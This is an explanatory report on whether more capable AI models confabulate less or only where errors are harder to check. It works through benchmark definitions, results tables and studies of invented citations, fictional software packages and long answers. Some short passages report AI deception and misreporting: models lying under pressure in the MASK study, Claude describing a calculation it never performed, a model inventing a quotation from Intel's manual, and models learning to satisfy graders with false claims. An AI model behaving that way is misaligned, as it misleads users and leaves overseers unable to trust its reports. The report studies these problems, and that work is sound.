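# Will more capable AI models confabulate less, or only in places that are harder to check?

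## What would it mean for confabulation to shrink or to move?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. These chatbots sometimes confabulate, meaning that they state something false but plausible without any sign of doubt. Benchmark makers usually call this hallucination. Some people expect these errors to die out as models improve, while others expect them to move to places where they are hard to catch. Both can happen at once, and much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

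In July 2025 the website of a small travel company, Tasmania Tours, published an AI-generated article that recommended the Weldborough Hot Springs, in the north-east of Tasmania. Weldborough has no hot springs, but tourists came looking for them. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that a group of 24 drivers made a detour to find the springs and asked at the pub nearby. The article listed the invented springs beside real ones at Hastings, in the south of the island, but a phone call to the pub would have exposed the mistake.

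### What counts as confabulation

Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination or confabulation. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest included answers such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1987". Such an answer may be wrong, but it warns the reader, so it does not count as confabulation. That term comes from medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in memory with false stories without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly than most people do, only for errors that survive every rewording of the question. The wider sense also includes errors that rewording would have fixed, which seems right for someone who asks once and acts on the answer.

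A lie also requires a belief that the speaker contradicts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact while pressuring them to misstate it, asked again in neutral terms, and counted conflicting answers as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to give more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Lying and confabulation can therefore move in opposite directions as models grow, so a fall in one is poor evidence about the other.

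Reasoning slips are another kind of error, in which the model has the facts it needs but works out the wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The question contained the whole word, and a related model that spells it out letter by letter reliably gets the count right. The line between reasoning slips and confabulation is less clear when a model makes up its reasoning too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which the company's model, Claude, was given a cosine that it could not easily work out. Claude's answer described a calculation, but the researchers examined the model's internal workings and found no evidence of one.

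An unfaithful summary misreports a document the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Either can fail without the other. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer above its search results, stated as fact that microscopic bees power computers. The claim was in its source, but the source was an April Fool's story. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses the incident to show how a system with no intent to deceive can still mislead.

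### Why a guess looks like a memory

A chatbot with no search tool can answer a question about a date only from its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from the billions of numerical weights set in training. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Einstein's birthday appears so often in the training text, with the same date, that the right answer gets nearly all the probability. For an obscure person's birthday, the model has learned what a birthday looks like but little about which date is correct, so the probability spreads over many dates, and the model can still give one of them as its answer.

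Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Each reply had the right form, and someone who asked only once would have had no hint that another try would produce a different date.

Missing knowledge is only one cause of confabulation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall when the question comes in an unfamiliar form. For example, a model may be able to name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club when the surrounding article leads up to the name, but fail when a user asks the question without that context.

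Models also carry some internal information about whether they can answer a question, but their doubt may not show in what they write. Anthropic's researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to say it has too little information. When the question concerns someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches that circuit off. Sometimes the signal fires for a name that the model recognises but knows nothing else about, and the model confabulates. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten fairly small models from five families. The models' internal scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but still favoured giving an answer on an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones.

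### The terms of measurement

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, supplies several standard definitions. Models answer short questions without tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the grading with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a reliable source, the question counts as not attempted. Such a reply is an abstention, which means that the model declines to answer or says it does not know.

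Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining replies. Then:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct.
- Overall error share = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among all questions. It equals (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

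A model's hallucination rate can rise while the share of all questions it answers wrongly falls, though people often confuse the two measures. Suppose its accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and its hallucination rate from 60% to 90%. It now abstains on a smaller share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but its overall error share has halved, from 36% to 18%, because it answers more questions correctly. A more accurate model can also give more wrong answers than a less accurate one if it abstains less. In the benchmark's first results, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and Claude 4.5 Haiku only 16%, but Haiku abstained so much more that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, against about 49% for GPT-5.

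Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration alone does not make a model truthful. A model that is 30% sure of its answers about birthdays, and right 30% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but if it states those dates without hedging, it will confabulate in seven cases out of ten.

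None of these measures records how hard an error is to discover, that is, how much time, skill and access someone needs to find out whether a claim is true. For the hot springs, a phone call was enough. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists the work needed to check a scientific paper: finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. An author writes the argument down once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat this work. Checking even short texts can be expensive. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built on machine-written misinformation, reports that producing an article with the cheapest models costs about 0.1 cents, while having an AI agent fact-check it costs more than 20 cents.

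The overseer is the person or model responsible for catching a model's errors. This could be a user, an expert reviewer, a grader during training or another model. An undetected error is a false claim that passes the overseer's check.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Errors might become less common for every kind of claim. If a better model halves its error rate on each kind and people keep asking for the same things, the total number of errors halves and each kind's share of them stays the same.

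Errors might instead fall faster where checking is easy, so that a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to check even though the total falls. One reason to expect this is that training mostly removes errors that some grader can spot. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that graders which are sound, easy to run and hard to game exist only for formal domains, namely mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Elsewhere developers rely on human raters or other models, and a model under enough training pressure can learn to satisfy those graders with false claims. The list seems to leave out plain facts, since a grader who has the right date can easily mark a wrong one. The argument is stronger for diagnoses, forecasts and strategic advice.

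Hard-to-check errors might also rise in absolute number because people give models harder work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that a person could verify in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes can't be checked that quickly, and they expect competition to push companies into using the output unverified. The paper presents an economic model and doesn't count errors, but it suggests that the number of errors depends on what people ask for as well as on how good the model is. Benchmarks with fixed questions can't measure the effect of people asking for harder work.

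An invented example shows the difference between the three. An old model makes 1,000 claims, 900 easy to check and 100 hard. It gets 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones wrong. A new model has error rates of 1% and 15%. At first it does the same work, but its users are impressed and move to an even split of easy and hard claims. Throughout, overseers catch 90% of the errors in easy claims and 30% of those in hard claims.

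| Invented figures | Old model | New model, same work | New model, harder work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy / hard claims | 900 / 100 | 900 / 100 | 500 / 500 |
| Easy errors | 90 | 9 | 5 |
| Hard errors | 30 | 15 | 75 |
| All errors | 120 | 24 | 80 |
| Hard share of errors | 25% | 62.5% | 93.75% |
| Undetected errors | 30 | 11.4 | 53 |

With the same work, total errors fall by four fifths, hard errors halve, and undetected errors fall from 30 to 11.4. The hard share still rises from 25% to 62.5%, so a user could truthfully complain that most of the remaining mistakes are difficult to spot, even though there are fewer hard errors than before.

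After the move to harder work, the new model makes fewer errors in total than the old one did (80 against 120), but more of them go undetected (53 against 30). Its error rates are the same in both of its columns; only the work has changed. A smaller shift could also increase undetected errors. On these figures, they return to the old level of 30 once about 280 of the 1,000 claims are hard, whereas the total does not return to 120 until nearly 790 are. Between those points, someone who tracked only the total would see an improvement even though more errors were going undetected than before.

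The example holds the catch rates fixed, although better tools could raise them and more persuasive writing could lower them. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, but a missed error in a drug dose can do far more harm than an invented hot spring.

### Rare facts and facts that are hard to check

How rare a fact is and how hard it is to check are separate properties, so a model's errors about obscure facts may still be easy to catch. Rarity is how seldom a fact appears in training text, which affects whether a model will have learned it. Researchers call the many facts that each appear seldom the long tail. How hard a fact is to check affects whether anyone will notice when the model gets it wrong.

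*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a sample question from AA-Omniscience: in what year did the philosopher Paul Redding introduce the phrase "the myth of ..."? Few people could answer from memory, but someone with the right book or a search engine might find the answer in a minute. By contrast, business writing is full of judgements like "The campaign failed mainly because it launched too late", so a model's training data includes many examples, but there may be no record that would show whether this particular one is true.

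*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI-assisted work, separating how novel a task is from how easily its output can be verified automatically. A new algorithm with a test suite is novel and easy to verify. A standard report is routine, but a person still has to read it through to check it.

The distinction also limits what a benchmark can show. Graders need to know the right answer to every question, and Jackson and colleagues took theirs from authoritative publications and kept only questions with a single short answer. A test built that way can cover many obscure facts but include very few of the claims that take the most work to check.

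## Have factual error rates fallen as models improved?

Error rates have fallen considerably since 2024 on closed-book tests, in which a model answers short factual questions without a search tool or documents. On AA-Omniscience, the highest share of correct answers rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% the following autumn. Wrong answers also became rarer, but less steadily, because some models that know more also guess more.

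### Trivia tests

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024. Human workers wrote its short questions, and OpenAI kept those that were difficult for GPT-4. In OpenAI's first results, its best model, o1-preview, answered about 43% correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that some answers in the test's key were wrong, some topics were overrepresented and some questions largely repeated others. Wrong answers in the key matter more as models improve, because a model that gets those questions right is marked wrong. Haas and colleagues removed the duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which left 1,000 questions.

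SimpleQA Verified scores models by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts a fraction *A* of the questions and gets a fraction *C* of the whole set right, its F1 is 2*C* / (1 + *A*). A model therefore scores higher if it declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.6 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.

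Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) also gives plain accuracy on the same questions, which was 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Together with the F1 score, the 54.5% implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted about 96% of the questions and answered roughly 42% of the full set wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro either abstained or answered wrongly on 27.9%, so it gave at least about a third fewer wrong answers.

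Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, contains 2,104 trivia questions, half public and half private, whose answers are all in Wikipedia. One example is who played harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files*. Google DeepMind reports that the error rate on this part fell by 35% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The suite measures accuracy, so "error" here presumably includes abstentions. Errors on SimpleQA Verified, counted the same way, fell by 39%. The two results are similar, but Google created both tests and both models.

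The research group Epoch AI, which also runs SimpleQA Verified, found that accuracy depended heavily on how readily each model guessed. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Haiku therefore could not have scored above 18%, however much it knew. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and to give their best guess. Among the models it re-tested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the old scores. The new scores measure knowledge more directly, but they are no longer much use for measuring confabulation, since a model that guesses on request isn't presenting the guess as fact.

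### A test that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience is better suited to tracking confabulation because it lets models decline to answer and deducts points for errors. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 drafts the questions, discards or rewrites ambiguous ones, and tests the questions on models from many companies to make sure they are hard enough. All the questions are in English, and many of their sources come from the United States and Britain.

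The grading is strict. If the answer key says that a feature of NumPy, a programming library, first appeared in version 1.5.0, the answer "1.5" counts as incorrect. Some of the counted errors would therefore mislead hardly anyone. A reply that admits ignorance but then mentions two possible names counts as an abstention.

Each correct answer earns +1, each incorrect answer −1, and abstentions and partial answers 0. In the notation introduced earlier,

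Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The scale runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or declines every question. Of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested at the launch in November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro appeared soon afterwards and scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives its accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Jackson and colleagues' accuracy ranking with 57%. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 65%. Its successor, Fable 5.1, reached 67% before Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October.

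All the models in the following table were tested on the original version. The overall error share is accuracy minus net score, and the hallucination rate is calculated from that share.

| Model and date of listing | Accuracy | Net score | Overall error share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, soon after launch | 54% | 13 | 41% | 88% |
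| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 61% | 37 | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 15 points higher than that of Grok 4, the most accurate model at launch, but it gave slightly more wrong answers (41% of all questions, against 39%). When it didn't have the right answer, it usually guessed. The drop in wrong answers came in 2026. Excluding partial answers, 46% of Claude 4.1 Opus's answers to these questions were wrong, compared with 25% of Fable 5's. But Fable 5's hallucination rate was higher, at 63% against 48%.

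Some of the improvement may have come from later models training on the test questions, since Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the 6,000 at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the usual scale, for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public questions alone. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scored only 43 on the full set. Training on the public questions might explain the gap, but the two runs also differed in other ways. For example, Fable 5.1 has safety filters that send some questions to an older Claude model. Even if such training explained the whole gap, the public questions are only a tenth of the set, so it would have raised the full score by less than two points, far too little to account for the rise from 5 to 43. A change of grading model in August 2026 also had little effect, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

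In one of Anthropic's own evaluations, a newer model made more errors than its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on most of the company's capability tests, but on the public AA-Omniscience questions it abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. The two Fable rows in the table show the same pattern on the full question set, with accuracy and error each two points higher and the net score unchanged.

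### Knowing more and guessing less

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, separates knowledge from restraint even more clearly. Its scores can't be compared with those in the table above, because the questions are different. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *x* is the share it gets right, then *x* − 0.11(1 − *x*) = 0.54, so its accuracy is about 59%.

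Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can be no higher than the third-place score of 46. Because the model makes so few errors, this means its accuracy is at most about 48%.

| Out of 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
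| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 at most | 2 to 4 | 50 or more | 4% |

Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers but makes at least five times as many errors as Argon. Which model is preferable depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, and Carbon beats Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point, which would put Fable 5.1 at 57 and Carbon at 56. A heavier penalty seems more sensible for drug doses. At three points per error, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

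*Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general capability index, so its restraint isn't a sign of a weak model. The report attributes Argon's gains partly to lower hallucination. Only months earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined just 2% of Epoch AI's bare questions. The two models were tested on different questions, so the comparison is loose, but Google has probably changed how it trains its models to handle uncertainty.

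A very weak model can have a low hallucination rate too. In August 2026, the lowest rate on the original test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. It must have declined almost every question it could not answer. Argon's rate is similar, but the two models would be very different to use.

Jackson and colleagues plotted their launch results against parameter counts and found that larger models were more accurate, but that their hallucination rates were not consistently lower. In their announcement, they give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. It had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less. These charts, like the size charts for version 1.1, include only models whose weights are public, so they leave out Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main models. General ability was also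 a poor guide to performance on this test. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored badly on it despite scoring well on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

The launch results also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a lighter model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A single error rate therefore omits differences between subjects that matter to someone who uses a model for one kind of work.

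### The questions get harder as the models improve

A benchmark stops being useful once most models can answer its questions, so its makers replace those questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company halved its test to 3,000 questions in version 1.1 by removing the 600 it had published and the saturated ones, which no longer separate the models. The company also added new questions and fixed some that were ambiguous or mistaken. Most models score lower on the new version, although the models have not changed.

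Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and the test's makers then remove 50 questions that every model gets right. The model now has 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its error share has doubled from 20% to 40%, even though its answers to the remaining questions haven't changed.

SimpleQA's questions were selected in a similar way. They had to be difficult for GPT-4 at the start, and a later filter favoured those that were also difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests that were meant to last for years.

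Fable 5.1's 22% applies to questions that Artificial Analysis chose because models struggle with them, so its error share on the facts that people usually ask about is probably much lower. The level of error on the newest test is also weak evidence of the long-term trend. If each new test starts where the last one became too easy, the best model's score could stay at about the same level for years even as models stopped making errors on one set of facts after another. Only a fixed set of questions, such as the original AA-Omniscience, can show whether a given group of errors has shrunk.

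### Only answers that someone can check

The new questions are harder for models, but not necessarily harder for people to check. Questions in SimpleQA Verified, like those in AA-Omniscience, have short answers. By Epoch AI's count, about three quarters of the SimpleQA Verified answers are dates, people, numbers or places. A grader can compare such an answer with the key in seconds, and a user with the right source could check it nearly as fast.

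AA-Omniscience requires each question to have a single short answer, so its question-writing program narrowed or discarded some drafts that didn't. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, meaning how far a party that breaks a contract is liable for distant consequences. Many cases do, so the program narrowed the question to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The revised question is a fairer test, but a client is more likely to ask something like the first version, or whether a particular loss is too remote to recover. A lawyer might need hours to find the flaw in a plausible reply to such a question. The program discarded another draft, about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given price, because it was too ambiguous to have a single answer.

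Closed-book benchmarks therefore exclude the claims that are hardest to check. A model could halve its errors on all of these tests and still be wrong as often as before about why a campaign failed or whether a merger will succeed. The fall in closed-book errors is good evidence that models confabulate less about facts that are easy to look up, but it doesn't show whether confabulation has declined generally or shifted towards claims that are harder to check.

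Tests of longer work cover more of this, but checking is a problem there too. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, models write reports and build spreadsheets for simulated business projects with thousands of source files. A grading model checks the result against a list of criteria without seeing those files. Its instructions are to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", not whether the sources support the claims. The grader can still catch a wrong figure if the criteria include the right one, but a well-formed citation to a document that doesn't support the claim could pass.

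Artificial Analysis handles this differently in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, which contains 120 tasks. Judges compare each piece of work with the task's source documents, and one material hallucination reduces the score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. Judges can do this because each task comes with the documents needed to check the work.

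## Which kinds of confabulation disappear first?

Some kinds of confabulation have become rare much faster than others. In a 2023 test, more than half of the works ChatGPT cited did not exist, but the best recent models rarely invent a reference. Models also invent software packages less often than they used to, though many still write confident instructions for packages that nobody has published. A quick search would expose either mistake, so ease of checking can't be the only reason some errors disappear before others.

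### Old findings, new models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models to see how long such findings stay true. For each finding, they ran the same test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to the results by release date and used it to estimate the effect as of 30 September 2026.

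Their relative effect size compares this estimate with the original result. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as the original paper reported, and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired once the value falls to 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text |
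| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing package names, hallucinating in niche domains, failing questions that combine two facts |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own output when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the 50 findings are about other topics, such as social bias or arithmetic, so the 44% isn't an estimate of how much confabulation has disappeared. The most relevant findings are about invented citations, invented package names and niche domains, and only the one about citations has expired.

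Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews, then tried to find every work it cited. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent citations, though some still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets their results as showing that the best models invent almost no citations or none. The number of invented references that reach published papers also depends on which models people use and whether they check the citations.

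How often models invent references depends on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. Such topics have many famous papers, so a model can fill a reading list with works it has learned well.

The verdicts are relative, so they can't be used to rank today's error rates. Suppose one error falls from 50% of answers to 9% and another falls from 5% to 2%. The first has expired (a value of 0.18), while the second has only weakened (0.4), even though the second is now much rarer than the first. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in a few models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all of them.

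Published error rates go out of date quickly. Most of the claims Queen and Zou tested had stopped holding or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Turner points to an April 2026 journal article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

### Impossible algorithms and packages that don't exist

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models notice that a programming request has no solution. They wrote 270 such requests in six programming languages. Some are mathematically impossible, such as counting exactly how many distinct items are in a data stream of any length, using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry) that nobody has published. Another 91 requests differ from an impossible one by a small edit that makes them solvable,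 so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

Dasu and colleagues separate hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it relies on. A sorting program with a wrong boundary passes this test, so it has a bug, but a program that imports torchtext.secure_tokenizers contains a hallucination because that module doesn't exist.

They gave the requests to 17 models with public weights, from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses using a note that explained why each request was impossible, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases, they did something sensible, such as correcting a misspelled name. They refused only once in 1,547 responses to solvable requests.

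| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Hallucinations about theoretical impossibilities fell by about three fifths from the smallest group of models to the largest, while those about nonexistent packages and features fell by less than a third. For JavaScript and Rust packages, the drop was only 15%. The rank correlation with model size was also weaker for nonexistent packages and features (−0.47, against −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities) and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

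The groups differ in more than size. The four smallest models all date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so newer training methods may explain part of the improvement. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because they share a training recipe and came out in the same year. The larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical requests, while the smaller, with about 20 billion, hallucinated on 30%. The larger model did no better on requests involving nonexistent packages and features, where it hallucinated on 80% and the smaller on 79%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, fabricated an answer for every nonexistent JavaScript and Rust package.

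A likely reason is that textbooks and forums discuss theoretical limits such as the halting problem at length, so a model can learn to suspect any program said to solve it, but no text lists the packages that don't exist. To reject a plausible package name, a model has to know the registry well enough to notice that the name is missing, and a name such as dotenv-vault-lite looks much like the real ones. When asked how to use it, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also hallucinated.

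The results for misspellings fit this explanation. Models fabricated answers for 14% of misspelled package names, but for 94% of correctly spelled, fictional JavaScript packages. The figure for nonexistent Java features was 33%, so the programming language also matters. The wording of the request matters too. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that sounded like routine work on internal documentation, but on 43% of those phrased as a question from someone learning the language.

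One large model, the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax-M3, did much better, hallucinating on 31% of the nonexistent packages and features. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. On 28 of the 361 requests, it reasoned until it reached its output limit without answering, and it still didn't answer five of those when Dasu and colleagues raised the limit eightfold. But reasoning alone isn't enough. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same size and doesn't reason first.

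All 17 models have public weights, so these rates may not apply to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's main models. The rates also overstate how often a programmer would encounter the problem, because they come from requests that contain a false premise. On solvable requests, the models hallucinated 5% of the time.

This may also help explain why invented citations have declined faster. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to mention, but when a user asks about a particular package that doesn't exist, the model must either contradict the user or make something up.

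### Easy to check, but still common

Anyone can look up a package name in its registry within seconds, and software can do so automatically. If errors lasted longest where checking is hardest, invented package names should have been among the first to disappear. They have persisted, which is evidence against assuming that the errors that remain are the ones that are hard to check.

Dasu and colleagues recorded the stage at which each hallucination would come to light. Of the responses about nonexistent packages and features, 77% would fail when the program tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. Of those about theoretical impossibilities, 80% would run without trouble, and the only error would be a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation. The errors about theoretical impossibilities, which fell faster with model size, were therefore mostly harder to notice.

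For example, one request assumed that Intel's chips offer a guarantee about how they write to memory, which they don't. The larger gpt-oss model invented a quotation from Intel's manual to support this assumption and wrote code that depended on the guarantee. Such code can pass simple tests, and a programmer would need to know the hardware or read the manual to find the problem.

Of all the hallucinations, 43% would run and be wrong only in what they claimed. Dasu and colleagues report that this share did not vary with model size, so they found no sign that larger models' errors were harder to detect.

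An easy check helps only if someone makes it, and MiniMax-M3 attributed one of the invented packages to Microsoft, which gives a programmer less reason to look it up. Attackers can also register the names that models tend to invent and fill the packages with malicious code, a trick known as slopsquatting. A programmer who looks up the name will then find a real package. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the model attached the invented name to ordinary working code, so the code would run and a registry check would not reveal a problem.

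In 19% of all hallucinations, the response warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still supplied the code. This happened in 4% of the hallucinations from the two weakest models and 29% of those from the three best. Two thirds of all hallucinations had no caveat.

### Errors late in a long answer

A long answer gives a model more chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how error rates change from the start of an answer to its end. Eleven models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, wrote biographies and other long factual texts from memory. A Claude model split each text into individual claims and, in most of the tests, searched the web for evidence to support them.

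Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the probability *p* that a claim is unsupported at each point in the text. The main measure, degradation, is the relative rise from start to end:

Degradation = (*p*(end) − *p*(start)) / *p*(start).

The table gives the results for the Qwen3 family on a set of 401 open-ended prompts. The last column follows from the other two.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Unsupported at the start | Degradation | Unsupported at the end |
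|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% |

The paper bases its claim that bigger models are less reliable on degradation over an answer, which is about eleven times as high for the largest model as for the smallest. But each step up in size also lowers the error rate, at both the start and the end of an answer. The largest model's claims are more reliable at the end of its answers than the 1.7-billion-parameter model's are at the start. In absolute terms, the error rate rises most over an answer for the 4-billion-parameter model, by 23 percentage points, compared with 17 for the largest.

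A relative measure also has little room to grow when a model starts with a high error rate. Chakrabarti's headline figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, compares the 1.7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models on biographies. The smaller model starts with 90% of its claims unsupported, so its error rate could rise by at most 11% in relative terms, even if every later claim were false.

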